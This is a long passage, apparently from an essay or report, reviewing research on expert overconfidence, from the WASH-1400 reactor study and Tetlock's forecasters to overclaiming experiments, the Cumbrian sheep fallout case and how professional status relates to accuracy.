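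Large errors often come from a factor nobody thought to include. At the Large Electron Positron collider near Geneva, physicists took years to discover that electric current leaking from a nearby railway line was disturbing the accelerator's magnets. Other large errors are plain mistakes. In one comparison of radioactivity in water, a laboratory reported 139,352 units with an uncertainty of 0.82, when the true value was about 31.

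Bailey also found an exception when six of the most experienced national laboratories measured physical standards such as length and mass. They agreed much better, with few extreme disagreements. But they had as many extreme disagreements as anyone when they measured things like the mercury in salmon, so good calibration, at least here, depended on the task rather than the institution.

### Engineers, risk assessors and political experts

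Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke (1976) studied a task closer to estimating a danger than physicists' measurements of constants are. They asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict how high builders could raise a test embankment before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer also gave a range they judged to have a 50% chance of containing the height at failure. None of the seven ranges contained it.

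All seven engineers were predicting the behaviour of the same embankment with much the same theory, so any oddity in the clay would have skewed all their predictions. Their misses are therefore closer to one striking failure than to seven. If the predictions had been independent, well-calibrated engineers would all have missed only once in 128 attempts. Still, the task was at the centre of the engineers' own speciality, which is true of few calibration studies.

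A much larger body of evidence comes from structured expert elicitation, in which analysts who lack data formally question specialists and turn their answers into probability distributions. The specialists also answer test questions whose true values the analysts know or will soon learn. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviewed 17 years of such work from the Delft University of Technology. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) then analysed about 5,000 of the experts' 90% ranges, which are meant to contain the true value nine times in ten. Overconfidence differed significantly between studies, between experts in the same study and between questions. Some questions had several true values, such as the same measurement on different occasions, and these suggested that many questions had seemed difficult only because the true value happened to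 be an unlucky one.

Differences between experts affect whether an organisation can find people who know their limits. Lin and Bier think these differences justify giving some experts more weight than others. Lin and Wang are less hopeful in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*. They used a measure that records how far off a range was, not only whether it missed, and found less variation between experts than between questions.

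Expert overconfidence persists. *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* describes an elicitation in three African countries in which every individual expert failed the calibration test. Their ranges were narrow and missed the true values too often, even though the researchers had offered them training. In an earlier American study of the same kind, conducted in person, many experts were well calibrated.

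The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the most famous test of experts' forecasts, published as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, he collected some 27,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He typically offered three possible futures, such as a country's economy growing faster, growing more slowly or staying on course, and asked for the probability of each. The experts were better than chance at telling likelier outcomes from less likely ones, but they were worse calibrated than someone who assigned every outcome a probability of one third. They used extreme probabilities that their knowledge didn't justify. They also did no better in their own specialities than other well-informed people.

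Tetlock found that political experts in demand with the media were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. This doesn't show that fame causes overconfidence, since producers may well prefer a guest who already says "never" to one who says "probably not". Either way, the public would hear the less reliable forecasters. Tetlock's results are also weak evidence about how well an engineer knows the strength of a beam, because political forecasting, unlike engineering, has no agreed theory or laboratory tests.

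### The Reactor Safety Study

Nobody can test experts on thousands of meltdowns, so the nearest thing to a test of a major risk estimate is the history of the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the study, and Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed it with Saul Levine, a government official.

His team listed the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and followed each one through the success or failure of every safety system. They broke each system failure down into failures of pumps, valves and operators, for which they had some data or could make a judgement. They multiplied the probabilities along each path and added the results to get a total. They put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

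Multiplying failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose a main pump and its backup each fail once in 100 demands. Independent pumps would both fail once in 10,000 demands. But if one in twenty of each pump's failures comes from a flood that disables both, they will both fail about once in 1,700. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they rarely have good data on it.

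Some insiders saw the difficulty from the start. A history from the American Nuclear Society quotes the government safety official Stephen Hanauer asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" But in the published summary, the team presented its very low probabilities with a confidence that hid how uncertain they were, as the NRC now acknowledges in its own account of the period.

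After the study drew heavy criticism, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the study's method and called it an honest effort. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were in general "greatly understated".

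This is a finding of overprecision, and the group's reasons support it. The data were often inadequate, the team could not quantify common-cause failures well, and some of its statistics were wrong. Weak treatment of common causes probably made the risk look too small. But cautious assumptions borrowed from regulation made it look too large, and so did the team's inability to allow for operators who improvise, as they had during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

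The study team's response to criticism is also consistent with overconfidence. According to an NRC summary of the review, the staff sometimes ignored or evaded sound objections, and the study was so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to check it. The NRC then withdrew its support for the study's summary. In a statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International, it said it did not consider the overall risk figure reliable.

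The industry's defenders disputed how much too narrow the study's error bounds were. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in the journal Nuclear Technology, cites a report from the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, which concluded that the bounds were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly" so. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* offers little support for that defence. The firm judged the study's average estimate most likely 12 times too high and its error bounds 13 times too small. The two sides disagreed about the direction of the error in the estimate but agreed that Rasmussen's team had been too precise.

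### What three accidents can show

By 2012 the world's nuclear plants had run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number in that time is 0.5 to 0.75. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three core-damage events if the 2011 Fukushima disaster is treated as one event alongside Three Mile Island (1979) and Chernobyl (1986), or five if Fukushima's three melted reactors are counted separately.

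If Rasmussen's estimate were right and accidents were independent, the chance of three or more would be between about 1% and 4%, which suggests the estimate was too low. But three accidents are too few to determine the true rate precisely. With a total of 12,500 reactor-years, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 1,400 per reactor-year. The record is barely consistent with Rasmussen's figure, and also consistent with a risk 14 times higher. Each further year without a meltdown adds about 400 reactor-years and lowers the whole interval slightly.

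The three Fukushima reactors should count as one accident because the same tsunami struck them all. Counting them separately, for a total of five accidents, would make the estimate look much worse. Counting all three accident sites is also hard on Rasmussen's team, who analysed two American plants and made no claim about a Soviet reactor of a different design. American plants had run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years by the early 2010s, with one core melt. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number is 0.2 and the chance of at least one is 18%, so one core melt is not very surprising. Science Applications' correction fits the American record less well. If the true rate had been 12 times lower, the chance of even one American core melt would have been about 1 in 60.

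Six months after the Lewis report, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, cooling water escaped, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency supply. Rasmussen's team had already concluded that small leaks and human errors contributed a good deal to the total risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Rasmussen's team had correctly identified an important kind of accident, but they could not know its probability as precisely as they claimed.

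Later critics go further. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) cites several statistical studies and concludes that almost all of them find that safety analyses dramatically underestimate accident risk. It also cites the chairman of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, who said the industry was overconfident about risk. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis* estimates that the analyses understate the risk of events costing more than a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. Including costly accidents without a core melt gives researchers more events to count, but it tests a different prediction from Rasmussen's.

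More reactor-years will narrow the interval, but they won't solve two deeper problems. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points out that these calculations assume the events that start accidents are independent of the state of the plant's protections. At Fukushima, however, the flood that started the accident also disabled the backup generators. Operators also change their plants after each accident, so the record mixes older and newer risks.

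### Weather forecasters

Some experts know their limits very well. In the 1970s the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the decision theorist Robert Winkler compared American forecasters' stated chances of rain with how often it rained. When forecasters gave a 30% chance, it rained on roughly 30% of those occasions. Scott Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also show little or no overconfidence, and notes that all three groups get regular feedback on their judgements.

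The usual explanation for overconfidence is a lack of feedback. A forecaster who states a chance of rain every day has 3,650 outcomes to learn from after ten years. With 100 reactors and a meltdown risk of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, a safety analyst would wait 200 years on average for a single meltdown. An engineer estimating the chance of losing a Space Shuttle gets little more feedback. If this explanation is right, overconfidence comes from the lack of feedback rather than from expertise itself, and it should be worst for new technologies and rare disasters.

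Fast feedback does not seem to be enough, however. McKenzie and colleagues describe a study of foreign-exchange forecasters, who can check their predictions within a day. The forecasters' 90% ranges for rates one day and one week ahead contained the actual rate only 40% to 56% of the time, no better than the ranges of informed novices. Weather forecasters have the further advantage of writing down a number that others can score. A currency trader who loses money does not learn from the loss whether his range was too narrow. Comparing the professions can't show which condition matters most, because weather, bridge and currencies differ in many other ways.

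In an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Fischhoff concludes that one can't tell whether an expert advising the public resembles Tetlock's experts or Murphy and Winkler's unless she states her confidence explicitly and somebody checks it against experience.

### Is the overconfidence real?

Some psychologists argue that much of the overconfidence found in experiments comes from how researchers choose the questions. The contrast Moore and Healy describe between hard tasks, on which people are too confident, and easy ones is known as the hard–easy effect. A researcher who picks difficult or misleading questions will therefore find overconfidence. Peter Juslin reported in 1993 that people were well calibrated when he drew the questions at random from a natural set, such as all the cities in a country.

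Regression to the mean can also create apparent overconfidence. An inspector might correctly judge that 200 pumps each have an 80% chance of lasting the year and that another 100 each have a 90% chance, but make mistakes when writing the figures down. In each group, she writes a figure ten points too high for a quarter of the pumps, ten points too low for another quarter, and the correct figure for the rest. She then labels 50 pumps from each group "90%", and 85 of those 100 will last, so she looks overconfident by five points. She labels 50 pumps "70%", and 40 of them will last, so there she looks underconfident by ten points. Her average stated chance over all 300 pumps is exactly right.

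Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson (2000) argued that the hard–easy effect almost disappears once researchers allow for statistical artefacts of this sort. This is a strong argument against studies that look only at people's most confident answers. It is weaker against tests with 90% ranges, because every answer has the same stated confidence and researchers don't group the answers by confidence.

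Carelessness can lower the hit rate in these tests too, because making one range too narrow loses more hits than making another equally too wide gains. Suppose someone's errors follow a bell curve, and half of her 90% ranges are 50% too narrow while the rest are 50% too wide. Her hit rate would fall only to 79%. McKenzie and colleagues put typical hit rates between 30% and 60%, so even random slips this large can't account for them. The physical constants also weren't trick questions chosen by a psychologist.

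Difficulty still matters for the claim about experts, because risk assessors work on hard questions and anyone else who tried to answer them might do worse. To check this, McKenzie and colleagues gave 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information-technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert in one topic and novice in the other. Differences in age or schooling between the groups therefore could not easily explain the result.

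On questions with percentages as answers, the experts' 90% ranges contained the true answer 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that chance could explain. On questions about quantities, the experts did modestly better, at 43% against 36%. The experts' ranges on the percentage questions were closer to the truth, which should have made them right more often, but they were also narrower, which offset that advantage. A client who wants a good best guess should therefore still ask an expert, but should widen the range the expert gives.

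The experts' advantage over lay people was larger in a real emergency. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and 2,086 lay people in April 2020. Participants made four predictions about the end of the year, each with a range they were 75% sure would contain the outcome. Depending on the question, the range contained the outcome for 36% to 57% of the experts and 8% to 20% of the lay people. Lay people who were good with numbers did only slightly better than other lay people.

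The experts' median prediction for British deaths was 30,000 and the lay people's was 20,000, while the official count was 75,346. But the experts did not always underestimate the danger. They put the worldwide death rate among infected people at 10 in 1,000, about twice the later estimate. The researchers had found the expert volunteers through social media, and three of the four "true" answers were estimates, but the gap between the groups is still too wide to dismiss. It counts against the idea that expertise generally makes overprecision worse, though the experts' many misses show that knowledge had removed only part of it.

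Lay people seem to overestimate how well experts know the limits of their own estimates. McKenzie and colleagues described their first experiment to another 136 students and asked them to guess the hit rates on the percentage questions. The students guessed 48% for novices, not far above the actual 41%. They guessed about 75% for experts, but the actual rate was 44%.

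## Does specialisation make people too sure?

Experts' ranges are too narrow, but in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment the novices' ranges missed the true value nearly as often. Overprecision among experts therefore doesn't show that specialising causes it. Psychologists and sociologists have suggested several ways it could. People who see themselves as experts may claim knowledge they don't have. People who can call on experts may mistake the experts' understanding for their own. Specialists may also trust a method or an assumption in conditions where nobody has tested it.

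### Knowing about things that do not exist

Psychologists say people are "overclaiming" when they claim to know about something that doesn't exist. Researchers can detect this by asking people about things the researchers have made up. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) used this method in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* to test whether people who consider themselves knowledgeable overclaim more.

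*Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one study in which 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve terms were real, such as inflation and home equity, but the researchers had made up the other three: pre-rated stocks, fixed-rate deduction and annualized credit. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

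To check whether participants were simply showing off, the researchers warned 49 people in another study that some of the terms were fictitious. Those who rated their own knowledge highly were still more likely to claim familiarity with "meta-toxins" and "bio-sexual". In a further study, the researchers gave people an easy geography quiz, a hard one or none. People who took the easy quiz thought afterwards that they knew more about geography, and were more likely to say they knew of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. The researchers assigned the quizzes at random, so this is good evidence that feeling knowledgeable causes overclaiming.

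These studies are weaker evidence about experts, because they mostly measured how expert people felt, and an easy quiz makes people feel expert without teaching them anything. Fradera (2015) summarised the work for the British Psychological Society under the title *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, which goes beyond the findings.

The same researchers later found that actual knowledge has the opposite effect. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) pooled 17 of their own studies and also compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology. People who knew more about a subject overclaimed less, and knowledge helped most among those who considered themselves experts. The researchers describe the protection as modest. They also found that knowledgeable people judge more automatically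 whether they know a term, whereas others deliberate and may wrongly come to feel that it is familiar. For example, someone who works out a likely meaning for "annualized credit" can mistake that guess for a memory.

Specialists usually both know more and feel more expert than other people, and these two differences have opposite effects on overclaiming. Suppose each extra point of confidence makes a person 3 percentage points more likely to claim to know a fake term, and each extra point of knowledge makes her 2 percentage points less likely. A short course that adds four points of confidence and three of knowledge would make her 6 percentage points more likely to overclaim. If years of practice then add two points of confidence and ten of knowledge, she would be 14 percentage points less likely to overclaim than she was after the course.

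There is evidence for the first half of this pattern. In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, Atir and Dunning found that students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more knowledge of invented finance terms than students in a comparison class. The same happened with a class on psychology and law, where students' overclaiming remained higher two years later. Because students choose their classes, the researchers also ran experiments that randomly assigned people to introductory training on either GPS or another topic. The GPS group overclaimed more and was also more confident about real GPS material that the training had not covered.

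This is the best evidence that training itself can make people too sure, because random assignment rules out the possibility that confident people chose the training. But the experiments studied only beginners, so they can't show whether later training corrected the effect in, for example, a toxicologist with 20 years' experience.

### Explaining a zipper, or one's own degree

Explaining how something works is harder than recognising a term, and closer to what a risk assessor has to do. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own ability to explain. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants first rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question about each that required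 understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain them than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. One plausible reason is that people notice at once when they don't know a capital, but someone who can picture a zipper's slider may feel that she knows what it does to the teeth.

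Fourteen years later, Keil and Matthew Fisher asked whether specialists avoid the illusion. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), they found that people with more education accurately judged how well they could explain familiar topics, but overrated how well they could explain topics from the subject they had studied at college. A further experiment traced the error to forgetting. Graduates remembered having understood the material but didn't realise how much detail they had lost.

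This finding matches the charge against specialists more closely than overclaiming does, because people did worse in their own subject than outside it. However, the "experts" were people with a college major. An engineer who calculates crack growth every week is unlikely to forget how. The finding better fits a specialist who learned a subject thoroughly, moved on to other work, and still answers questions about it.

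The drop in ratings is also hard to interpret. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining one thing lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things. Someone who has just failed to explain a zipper may lose confidence in general. If so, the size of the drop doesn't measure the gaps in her knowledge of a particular subject.

Working scientists have been tested less in this way. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, and that a model that predicts well makes this worse. The paper is an essay, not an experiment, but one of its examples involves a scientist as able as Isaac Newton. In the 1690s someone asked him which of three outcomes was most likely: at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least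 three with eighteen. Newton correctly calculated that it was the first; the chances are about 67%, 62% and 60%.

Newton also argued in words that the player with six dice has the better chance, because he wins whenever he throws a six, whereas the player with twelve can throw a six and win nothing. The same reasoning would apply to loaded dice that show a six a quarter of the time, but with those dice the player with twelve has the better chance, at 84% against 82%. Newton had the right answer but a faulty explanation for it, and he could have discovered the fault only by trying a different case.

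Patchy understanding may matter less in practice than this suggests. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, observes that science works even though scientists' understanding may be nearly as full of gaps as lay people's. Part of the reason is that designs can be tested. Shiffrin and colleagues mention that aircraft manufacturers test wing designs in wind tunnels instead of relying on equations alone. An engineer who overrates her understanding of airflow will find out in the tunnel, but no such test is possible for buried nuclear waste.

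### Borrowed understanding

People may also feel that they understand something because somebody else does. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Sloman and Rabb (2016) described newly discovered natural phenomena, such as a rock that glows without a light source. They told some participants that scientists understood the phenomenon and others that scientists didn't yet. Neither group received an explanation, but those told that scientists understood the phenomenon rated their own understanding higher.

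In the second of the four experiments, the effect disappeared among participants who were told that the scientists' explanation existed but was secret. People seem to count other people's knowledge as partly their own only when they think they could access it. This is somewhat reasonable, since a driver who says she knows how to get her car fixed may mean that she knows a good mechanic. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan found the effect in both China and the United States in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*.

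People who hear that scientists understand a phenomenon feel that they understand it better themselves, but they still think they understand very little. The Association for Psychological Science's *Believing That Others Understand Helps Us Feel That We Do, Too* reports that these people rated their own understanding at an average of 1.90 on a scale that runs up to seven.

These experiments tested people without specialist knowledge, so the results may not hold for experts. A structural engineer who works beside a seismologist can ask about earthquakes at any time. If access to knowledge makes people feel they have it, she may become too sure about ground movement, which she hasn't studied. Or she may become more cautious, because her colleague can correct her mistakes. Sloman and Rabb's results fit the first possibility but don't rule out the second.

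### Sheep on the Cumbrian fells

The best-known case of specialists applying an assumption where it did not hold began with the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. In early May, heavy rain brought down radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, where farmers graze sheep. Officials at first said there was no danger. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas and told farmers the ban would last about three weeks. In late July it extended the ban indefinitely. The last restrictions on British sheep ended in 2012.

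Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, interviewed the farmers and traced the mistaken forecast to an assumption that caesium would behave as it does in clay soils. There it binds tightly to the clay minerals, and roots take up little of it. Once rain had washed the caesium off the grass, sheep would therefore eat clean grass and gradually excrete what they had already absorbed. But the Cumbrian fells have acid, peaty soils with little clay, so the caesium stayed available to plants. The grass kept taking it up, and the sheep kept eating it.

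The scientists were right about clay, but they made the mistake of applying the result to a different soil and announcing a date without saying that it depended on the soil. They could have told farmers to expect three weeks if the fells behaved like clay and possibly years if they didn't. This would have required no more knowledge of chemistry, and the farmers could have planned for both.

The farmers couldn't have corrected the soil chemistry, but they knew about sheep, grass and the fells. Officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but the farmers knew there was too little of it and that they needed it for later in the year. Scientists also fenced sheep into plots on the fell to test whether spreading bentonite, a clay that binds caesium, would reduce contamination. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition if penned, which would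 spoil the comparison. According to Wynne, the scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reasons.

The farmers also wondered whether some of the caesium had come from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists said they could identify the Chernobyl caesium by its ratio of isotopes. The farmers had some reason to doubt such a firm claim, because an earlier firm forecast had failed. Wynne reports that scientists later attributed only about half of the contamination to Chernobyl and the rest to older sources, including the 1957 fire and bomb tests.

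One case can't show how often this happens. Wynne studied this forecast because it had failed, and nobody has counted the forecasts in which an assumption about soil held up. It also isn't clear that narrow training was to blame. Research on fallout from bomb tests in the 1960s had already found that plants take up more caesium from soils rich in organic matter, so some specialists could have spotted the error. The forecast may have failed because their knowledge didn't reach the people who made it.

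### Which lay people are experts?

Many readers took Wynne's study as an argument for giving the public a larger part in technical decisions. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) agreed that qualified scientists shouldn't decide alone, but asked where participation should stop, a question they called the Problem of Extension. Their colleagues had shown that useful knowledge exists outside the professions, but Collins and Evans thought this work gave no way to tell how much there is or who has it.

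Collins and Evans rejected the term "lay expertise" as a contradiction. They argued that if people with no special knowledge can be experts, anyone can, and the word is useless. In their view, the sheep farmers were experts who had learned from experience and had no certificates. They called such people "experience-based experts" and held that they belong to small specialist groups rather than being spread throughout the population. A Cumbrian shepherd knows how sheep use a fell, but a shopkeeper in the same village may know no more about it than a visiting physicist.

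They also distinguished two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise know enough to add to a field's work, while people with interactional expertise know enough to discuss it sensibly with those who do it. The farmers could contribute to the study of contaminated sheep, but they and the scientists needed someone who could talk to both groups. On this view, the Cumbrian scientists went wrong by overlooking other experts, and the case gives no general reason to prefer public opinion to specialist opinion.

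Collins and Evans wanted a rule because governments usually have to act before scientists agree. Historians can wait to see whose claims prove right before deciding who the experts were, but ministers in 1986 had to decide whether to let lambs go to market that summer.

Wynne replied in 2003 that Collins and Evans took for granted what the question was. Specialists may know best how much caesium a lamb contains, but deciding whether the issue is food safety, farmers' livelihoods or the nuclear industry's record is not a specialist matter. Both positions can be right, since the shepherd's knowledge gives him a claim to be heard about penned sheep, and anyone who lives there, including the shopkeeper, has a claim to be heard about what the government should protect.

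### Physicists, biologists and nuclear waste

If specialists carry assumptions from their training into their judgements of risk, people from different disciplines should judge the same risk differently. In 1993, Barke and Jenkins-Smith published a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers that found such differences. Life scientists saw greater risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also perceived more environmental risk overall, wanted stricter environmental management, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who hadn't consented to them.

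Maria Powell reported a similar division over nanotechnology in 2007. She interviewed scientists who developed the new materials, such as chemists, physicists and engineers, and scientists who studied their effects on health and the environment, such as toxicologists. The developers tended to think that the risks were small or much like those of existing materials. The scientists who studied the effects were more inclined to see new risks and to stress how little anyone knew.

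Training could produce these differences. A toxicologist spends her career looking at how substances harm living things, while a materials scientist learns mainly what a particle can do. But students who already worry about the environment may also choose biology over engineering. A survey or interviews at one point in time cannot separate these explanations, so researchers would have to question students before they begin their degrees and again afterwards. Self-selection would explain at least part of the gap if future biologists were already more worried about nuclear waste at 18, but training would be the better explanation if the gap appeared only during their studies.

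Some evidence suggests that training is not the only influence on scientists' judgments of risk. Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that, whatever their field, scientists in universities and in state and local government saw greater nuclear risks than those in federal organisations, private laboratories and business consulting. The life scientists' objection to imposing risks without consent is also a value that cell biology courses don't teach. But McPhetres and colleagues' five-week course on genetically modified food changed students' attitudes, so teaching can shift opinions about a technology.

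These differences suggest that a panel drawn from one discipline will look more united than scientists as a whole, and an outsider could easily mistake that unity for certainty. They don't show that anyone is overconfident, and neither does the gap between experts and the public.

### Do experts stop listening?

Ortega y Gasset and Laski thought that specialists become closed-minded as well as confident. In 2015 the psychologist Victor Ottati and colleagues reported experiments that seemed to support this view. They proposed that society allows experts to be more dogmatic than other people, so anyone who feels like an expert will become less willing to consider other views. They called this the earned dogmatism effect. In some experiments, people imagined situations where they were experts or novices. In others, people took an easy or a hard quiz about politics, which made them feel more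 or less knowledgeable, and then rated their own open-mindedness.

Robert Calin-Jageman repeated several of the experiments and reported in 2018 that the effect "occurs only with some manipulations of expertise". It appeared when people imagined being an expert, but not when they had succeeded or failed on a quiz. So people do seem to believe that experts have earned the right to be dogmatic, but making people feel knowledgeable doesn't reliably make them act dogmatically.

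The failed replications also justify some caution about the geography quiz in the 2015 study of overclaiming, because it used the same kind of manipulation. But that study measured something different, and the same researchers have found the link between feeling expert and overclaiming many times. None of the quiz experiments tested people with years of real experience, whose confidence may have survived many corrections.

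### When narrow knowledge helps

Knowing a subject can help people judge their own answers, because the knowledge needed to answer a question is often the knowledge needed to check it. For example, someone who can't follow a logical argument also can't see where her own goes wrong. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths repeated on a large scale a well-known study of why poor performers overrate themselves. They found that people who do badly are less able to tell which of their answers are correct.

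According to the John Templeton Foundation, Yuhan Han and David Dunning quizzed experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment to see how well each group knew the limits of its knowledge. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident when they were right. But when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the non-experts. A client can therefore trust the average expert more than the average amateur, but may still get no warning from the expert's tone that a particular answer is wrong.

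Specialising can reduce this problem if the specialist sees how her predictions turn out, as weather forecasters do. Suppose a soil chemist gives 90% ranges for the caesium content of grass on 200 peat plots, and only 70% of the results fall inside them. If her errors follow a bell curve, she needs to widen the ranges by about 60%. She can apply that correction next year because the new plots resemble the old ones. A general adviser who assesses peat one month and pipelines the next would have too few results from either to be sure how much to widen her ranges.

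The correction applies only to the kind of case that produced it. If the chemist moves to clay soils, or to another radioactive element, the 60% may be far too much or far too little, and she will need new results to find out. A peat specialist with good records could therefore be well calibrated on the fells but badly overconfident on clay soils a few miles away.

Practising self-evaluation may also help. Osterhage, Usher and colleagues found that first-semester biology students judged their own performance more accurately when the course gave them chances to evaluate it (*Opportunities for Self-Evaluation Increase Student Calibration in an Introductory Biology Course*, 2019). These students were beginners, like the finance students whose introductory class led them to claim they knew terms that didn't exist.

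## Do professional rank and career rewards favour confidence and distance from the public?

Colleagues decide which experts get promoted and sit on advisory committees, and clients and employers decide whom to pay. If these people prefer confident experts, or look down on work that involves the public, the experts who reach influential positions could be more confident and more distant from the public than the rest of their profession. This could happen even if specialising did not change anyone's judgement.

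### Prestige and purity

In *Status and Status Strain in the Professions* (1981), the American sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that professionals most admire colleagues whose work is "pure", meaning free of matters outside the profession's own knowledge. In medicine, a problem can become purer as doctors refer it onward. A family doctor may see a man with chest pain who also drinks, has lost his job and isn't sure he wants treatment. She picks out the medical problem and sends him to a cardiologist, who can concentrate on his heart. The cardiologist may consult a professor, who sees only the test results. On Abbott's account, doctors give the professor the most prestige and the family doctor the least.

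In Abbott's view, the public, unlike fellow professionals, gives most credit to those who deal directly with illness, crime or other disorder. Since colleagues have more say over careers than the public does, ambitious professionals move away from front-line work. If enough of them do so, the whole profession withdraws from the problems that earned it public respect. Abbott called this "professional regression".

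Abbott relied mainly on prestige rankings that other researchers had collected, especially in law and medicine. Edward Laumann and John Heinz, for example, had asked Chicago lawyers in the 1970s to rate legal specialities. Securities law came near the top and divorce law near the bottom. This fits Abbott's argument, because a divorce lawyer deals with angry couples and their children, while a securities lawyer deals mostly with rules. But securities lawyers also work for corporations and divorce lawyers for ordinary people, so those surveyed may instead have admired colleagues with powerful clients.

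In *Work and Honor in the Law*, Rebecca Sandefur (2001) tested both explanations on a later sample of Chicago lawyers and found some support for each. The lawyers esteemed pure work, but they also esteemed serving large and wealthy organisations and looked down on serving individuals, especially poor or powerless ones. Either preference could separate experts from the public. An engineer might avoid the people who live near a plant because their questions go beyond engineering, or because the plant's owner is a more prestigious client.

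Rankings of what professionals admire can't show that this admiration draws people away from the public. To test that, researchers would have to follow professionals through their careers and separate the effect of prestige from the effects of pay and working hours. Some outside involvements may also raise a professional's standing. An engineer who advises a minister, for example, spends much of her time on politics, but her colleagues may think more of her for it. *Professional Impurities*, a chapter that questions Abbott's thesis, describes impurities in expertise, jurisdictions, clients, organisations and politics, and argues that some enhance status while others threaten it.

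Abbott's argument could apply to risk assessment if experts give more credit for modelling an accident than for answering residents' questions about it, much as AI developers tend to rank building models above preparing data. The argument concerns distance from the public and doesn't predict that high-ranking professionals will be overconfident. They might become overconfident if they forget how much their colleagues removed from a problem before passing it on, but Abbott had no data on confidence or accuracy to test this.

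### Does standing track accuracy?

Professionals' distance from the public would do less harm if they promoted the colleagues who make the best estimates. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) checked whether experts' standing among their peers matched their accuracy. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people from fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology, ranging from near-beginners to people with 50 years' experience.

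Participants introduced themselves briefly, then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well each person would do on test questions about the workshop's subject. The researchers measured each person's status by the average rating from the other participants. Participants then answered five to ten factual questions, whose answers the researchers had taken from sources such as unpublished experimental results and regulators' databases. They saw each other's answers, in most cases discussed them, and answered again in private.

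The researchers measured how far each person's best guesses were from the truth. In the table, a positive correlation with accuracy means that people with higher status gave more accurate answers. (The published figures have the opposite sign because they measure error.)

| Subject of workshop | Status and years of experience | Status and accuracy, first answers | Status and accuracy, second answers |
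|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 0.55 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 0.49 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 0.51 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

More experienced participants tended to have higher status, but status was a poor predictor of accuracy. None of the twelve correlations with accuracy was statistically significant. Participants nevertheless agreed closely about who would do well. Their ratings of themselves correlated strongly with their peers' ratings of them (0.85 overall), even in workshops where most people were strangers and had heard each other speak for about a minute.

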